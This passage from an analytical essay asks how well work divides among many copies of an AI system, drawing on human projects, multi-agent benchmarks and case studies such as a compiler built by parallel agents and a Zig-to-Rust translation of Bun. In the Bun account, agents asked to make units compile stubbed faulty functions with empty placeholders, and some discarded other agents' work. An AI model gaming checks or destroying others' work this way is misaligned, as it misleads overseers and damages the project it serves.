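The case for needing a central person is strongest for the integrator. Bletchley, Los Alamos and Linux all filled their vacant posts quickly. When Condon left Los Alamos and Oppenheimer found no real replacement for him, administration suffered. The open-source figures also support this, but less clearly than they seem to, because the researchers counted a project as surviving only if a new core developer arrived. Projects that found none continued more slowly, but a lack of interest in those programs could explain both the slower work and the failure to find a new developer.

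In these records, a few people usually do the integrating, but it is less clear that their number has to be so small. Torvalds recalled that, more than 15 years before his break, there were painful arguments about how "Linus doesn't scale". The developers dealt with the problem by changing their tools, and Torvalds eventually wrote git to manage changes to the code. More than 100 maintainers now handle changes before they reach the mainline, and the continuity plan provides for finding "one or more replacements" for whoever runs the mainline. Several people can share the work if they can divide the subject among themselves, but they still have to agree on the decisions that affect all of it.

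The evidence is weakest for the claim that particular individuals were irreplaceable. Projects carried on after losing people who had seemed central, and outsiders revived fields after the leading scientists in them died. But this doesn't mean that anyone could have taken over, because the surviving open-source projects were often rescued by people who knew the code, and most of the successors at Bletchley, Los Alamos and Linux came from inside. Alexander and Milner-Barry had each spent more than two years at Bletchley before they took charge of a hut.

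## What carries over to many copies of an AI system

Unlike the new heads of Bletchley's huts, a second copy of an AI system doesn't need years to learn the job. The system is a computer file, so a developer with enough computers could run a hundred thousand copies at once. What the copies could achieve together depends on how well their work can be divided, and large human projects provide the longest record of dividing intellectual work.

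### The argument from copies

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. He thought collective intelligence was best suited to problems that divide easily into parts, which members can work on in parallel and check independently. He also doubted that numbers could always make up for quality, and asked whether an office building full of hacks could have written a book as good as *In Search of Lost Time*, the work of one solitary genius.

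Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel made a bolder argument in his essay *What fully automated firms will look like*. In the opening, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), he complains that most people think only about how intelligent a single AI system will be and overlook the collective advantages of workers that a company can copy, merge and multiply. Such a firm could have as many copies of its best engineer and its best manager as it could afford to run.

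Bostrom's condition concerns problems that someone can split up and check. The firm Patel describes could also copy whoever splits up the problems, so his argument needs a separate test.

### How copies differ from colleagues

Two differences between people and copies of one model make work easier to divide among the copies. Copies have the same training, so they share a vocabulary and a large stock of facts. Mary Frankel had to write out every step for the human computers at Los Alamos, whereas a developer can often give a model a short instruction. Copies also have no careers to protect, and a developer can at least give them all the same goal, whereas Germany's codebreaking agencies competed for staff and influence.

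Briefing is faster too, because a model can read in minutes what would take a new employee days. This reduces the training time that contributes to Brooks's law, but models need briefing much more often. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler in two weeks. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools and responding to the results. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions, or about 125 per agent, so each agent started afresh every two to three hours. A new session had no memory of earlier ones and spent significant time working out the state of the project, so Carlini told the agents to keep detailed notes for later sessions.

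These agents lost their working knowledge far more often than Hanford lost its builders, even though models don't resign. A developer can also withdraw all the copies of a model at once. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) omits Claude Sonnet 3.7 from two of its six tests because Anthropic retired the model in February 2026.

The shared training that helps copies communicate also gives them the same blind spots. Gowers's argument from luck depended on thirty people having independent chances of finding the right idea. Suppose one person in fifty has the necessary background. Thirty people picked at random have a 45 percent chance of including at least one who has it, but thirty copies of one person picked at random have only a 2 percent chance, because either all the copies have the background or none do. An AI model's output is partly random, so thirty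 attempts by the same model vary somewhat, but less than attempts by thirty differently trained people would.

Polymath also benefited from people who knew things the others didn't. A single model may already know more fields than any one mathematician, so it can supply some of this breadth, but a second copy adds no more. The copies also can't have learned from training what nobody had written down, such as the improvement that Philippe Michel and his colleagues brought to Polymath8.

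Developers could try to restore some variety by mixing models. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on difficult web searches. Mixed teams with a central coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated and voted scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger models. But the mixed teams included weaker models, so the test can't separate the benefit of variety from the harm from the weaker models.

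### Copies of the integrator

In 2026 the Linux networking maintainers had more patches than they could handle. Copying an integrator would help a great deal here, because a reader can judge most patches separately. A hundred copies of a good maintainer could read roughly a hundred times as many patches as one could.

Copying an integrator would help less with a design that is still changing. At the moment of copying, the two integrators know the same things. An hour later, one has decided how the program stores dates and the other how it sorts them, and neither knows about the other's decision. They can write to each other, but a message leaves out most of what its sender considered, and reading it takes time. If every copy has to keep up with every other, the number of pairs that have to communicate grows as it does for people.

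This argument applies only to decisions that affect several parts at once, since Linux has more than 100 maintainers who divide the subject among themselves. Even for those decisions, a model that makes them ten times as fast as a person would shorten the serial steps in Amdahl's formula, which adding copies can't do.

Merging copies is a more direct answer. If a developer could combine what two copies had learned during a day's work, one integrator would know both halves. Current agents communicate mostly in text, but Kim and colleagues think that future models might share their internal states directly, which could make coordination much easier. Direct sharing might weaken the argument considerably, but their experiments did not test it.

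They compared teams with a strong coordinator and weak workers against teams with a weak coordinator and strong workers. The teams with strong workers did better in all three model families they tried. This seems to count against the importance of integrators, but the task was again web search, where the coordinator only had to hand out searches and combine the answers. That requires much less understanding than designing a program.

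### One agent or several

The main experiment by Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents worked alone and a program joined their answers without comparing them. Centralized teams had a coordinator that assigned the work and checked the results. In decentralized teams, the agents debated with one another, and hybrid teams had both a coordinator and some direct discussion. The researchers tested nine models on four sets of tasks and eight of the models on two more, for a total of 260 combinations of model, task set and agent setup. Each team had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget as the single agent.

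The table shows the results for five of the six sets of tasks. The last two columns give each team's success rate relative to the single agent's.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web search | 31.8% | −35% | +9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | +6% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −15% | −2% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −39% |

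On the sixth set, which consisted of command-line tasks, independent teams did about 2 percent better than a single agent and centralized teams did 19 percent worse.

The financial questions divided well. One agent could read a company's filings while another looked at news about regulation and a third studied its operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. The steps in the Minecraft tasks had to happen in order, since each move changes which materials are available for the next. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to the crafting. The first two contributed nothing useful, but their messages used up part of the budget.

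Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. This complicates the comparison between Minecraft and finance, because the single agent was much better at Minecraft. But its success rate was about the same for software repairs, where teams fell behind it by far less, and higher for office work, where some teams beat it. The order of the steps therefore probably explains much of the Minecraft result.

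The teams also had to share the computing budget that one agent would have had, whereas a company that runs more copies usually pays for more computing. The experiment therefore shows whether splitting a fixed amount of computing is worthwhile, which is closer to Amdahl's question than to Gustafson's. With larger budgets, the teams' performance at Minecraft might have dropped less, though the extra agents would still have had little to do. The software and command-line results are also rough, because each combination was tested on only 20 problems.

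Discussion added many turns without raising the overall success rate above a single agent's. A single agent took about seven turns per task on average and succeeded 46.6 percent of the time, while a hybrid team took 44 turns and succeeded 45.2 percent of the time. Independent teams, which had no discussion, had a success rate of 37.0 percent. In these tests, coordination mostly made up for what was lost by splitting the work, except in finance, where it brought a large gain.

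The best team size was small. In a separate test with up to nine agents, teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and debating teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier. A newer experiment, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), had agents develop applications and measured how many tokens, or fragments of text, they used. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. Total use rose as teams grew, and beyond that point each extra agent added more tokens than the average agent had used. These figures don't show which teams built the best applications.

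### A compiler and its tests

Carlini's 16 agents worked on a much larger project than these benchmark tasks, a compiler that had to translate C programs, including the whole Linux kernel, into machine instructions. No agent directed the others. An agent claimed a task by creating a text file, and the version-control system prevented a second agent from claiming the same task. The Equational Theories Project had used a similar rule for its volunteers.

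At first the agents divided the work by test. Carlini had collected large sets of C programs with known correct results, and each agent could choose a different failing program and fix the cause. Once about 99 percent of the tests passed, each agent worked on getting a different small open-source project to compile.

This division of labor stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, because a failed kernel doesn't show which of its thousands of files is at fault. All sixteen agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so they did no better than a single agent.

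Carlini solved the problem with GCC, an established compiler that could already build the kernel correctly. He had GCC compile most of the files, chosen at random, and the new compiler handle the rest. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had translated its share correctly. If it failed, the test program could return some of those files to GCC and try again. If the new compiler gets one of 100 files wrong and each round halves the number of suspects, about seven rounds will find it. Different agents could search different files, so they found different bugs. Like the clicks in Simon's safe, GCC let the agents check one part while others were still wrong. Some dependence remained, because certain pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those pairs took further tests.

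The agents wrote about 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, using just under $20,000 of computing, and the compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor. They did some of the integration themselves. Carlini assigned one agent to merge duplicate code and another to criticize and improve the program's structure. But he spent most of his effort on the tests and the working environment, and he thought of using GCC.

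The project also reached a limit. New features kept breaking old ones, and Carlini tried hard to fix several remaining faults without fully succeeding. The compiler still needed GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the code it produced ran more slowly than code from GCC with all of GCC's optimizations turned off. An earlier model, Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not build any large real project. Opus 4.6 went further, and later models may too, but this improvement came from a better model rather than from more copies of the same one.

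Chris Lattner, a programmer known for his work on compilers, reviewed the code. According to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026), Lattner concluded that AI was automating the writing of code, which made design and stewardship more important. He also thought translating existing programs into other languages was becoming a job for AI.

### Translating Bun

Jarred Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports a translation of this kind. He had written Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in the language Zig. He wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. The Zig version had 535,496 lines in 1,448 files. In May 2026, he replaced it in 11 days with up to 64 agents working at once. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. This estimate is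 untested, and he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and develops the model he used.

Most of the division of work came from the structure of the original program. Each Zig file became one Rust file, so an agent could translate it without waiting for the others. Before the agents started, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with the model how to write each common Zig pattern in Rust. The model turned the discussion into a guide that every agent followed, an example of what Thompson calls coordination by standardization. Sumner tried the procedure on three files before running it on every file.

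The agents still got in each other's way. Within two minutes of the start of the full run, some had used commands that set aside or discarded other agents' unfinished work. Sumner banned those commands and divided the agents among four separate copies of the code.

The plan also had to change once the files existed. Sumner wanted about 100 units that the Rust compiler could process separately, but parts of the old program depended on one another in circles. Agents worked out where the tangled code should go and moved it. This revealed about 16,000 errors, which 64 agents divided up by unit. The agents therefore did some of the dividing as well as the work within each unit, although they were adjusting the structure of an existing program.

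For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults and a fourth made corrections. The reviewers were copies of the same model, but Sumner gave them only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning. They caught errors such as the program releasing memory that another component was still using. Copies with different information can evidently check one another to some extent.

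Bun's existing tests made more than a million separate checks and did not depend on the language Bun was written in. After the first complete run, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and eventually every file passed. The new version still introduced 19 known faults. One came from a line that both checked a value and updated a record. In Zig the line always ran, but Rust left it out of the released version, so the update never happened. Most of the faults came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. The writer and the reviewers may have missed these faults because they shared a blind spot, but human translators could easily make the same mistake.

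The translated program went into wide use. Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which indicated that the tool was running the new Bun. Sumner had watched the agents for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when they went wrong. For example, when he asked them to make every unit compile, they began replacing faulty functions with empty placeholders. He told the reviewers to reject code that needed a long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

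Both projects had a standard for correct results before the agents started. The compiler could be checked against GCC and large collections of test programs, and the new version of Bun could be checked against the old one. The projects are good evidence that many copies can do work with independent checks, but much weaker evidence that copies could invent a design of this size together.

### More code, fewer releases

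Most software changes have no finished original to match, and people usually decide whether to accept them. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub to study what happens to the extra code written with AI tools. It compares each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effects of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

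| Measure | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (recorded changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline down the table to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage in which both count equally, their type of model gives

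output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the code coming in and H is the human effort. If both start at 1, the output is 1. Doubling the code raises it to 1.21. Even an unlimited supply of code can't raise it above 1.26 unless people do more work or AI takes over some of their part.

Counting releases may understate the gain, since one release can contain many more improvements than another. But the researchers also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps had grown overall, and found no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet.

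At one software company, the pressure fell on reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling accepted pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company reached it in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12 percent when they first used AI and continued to grow with experience. The gains were largest in newer collections of code and barely visible in the oldest ones.

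By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests. Automated review covered more of them than human review did, and the people who still reviewed code increasingly approved it without comment. Sumner had deliberately let programs check most of the code that programs wrote, and the company had begun to do the same gradually.

He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later had to undo, or in repairs soon after a change. That is encouraging, but these measures mostly reflect faults that someone noticed. A company whose reviewers read less closely may take longer to find a silent fault like Heartbleed.
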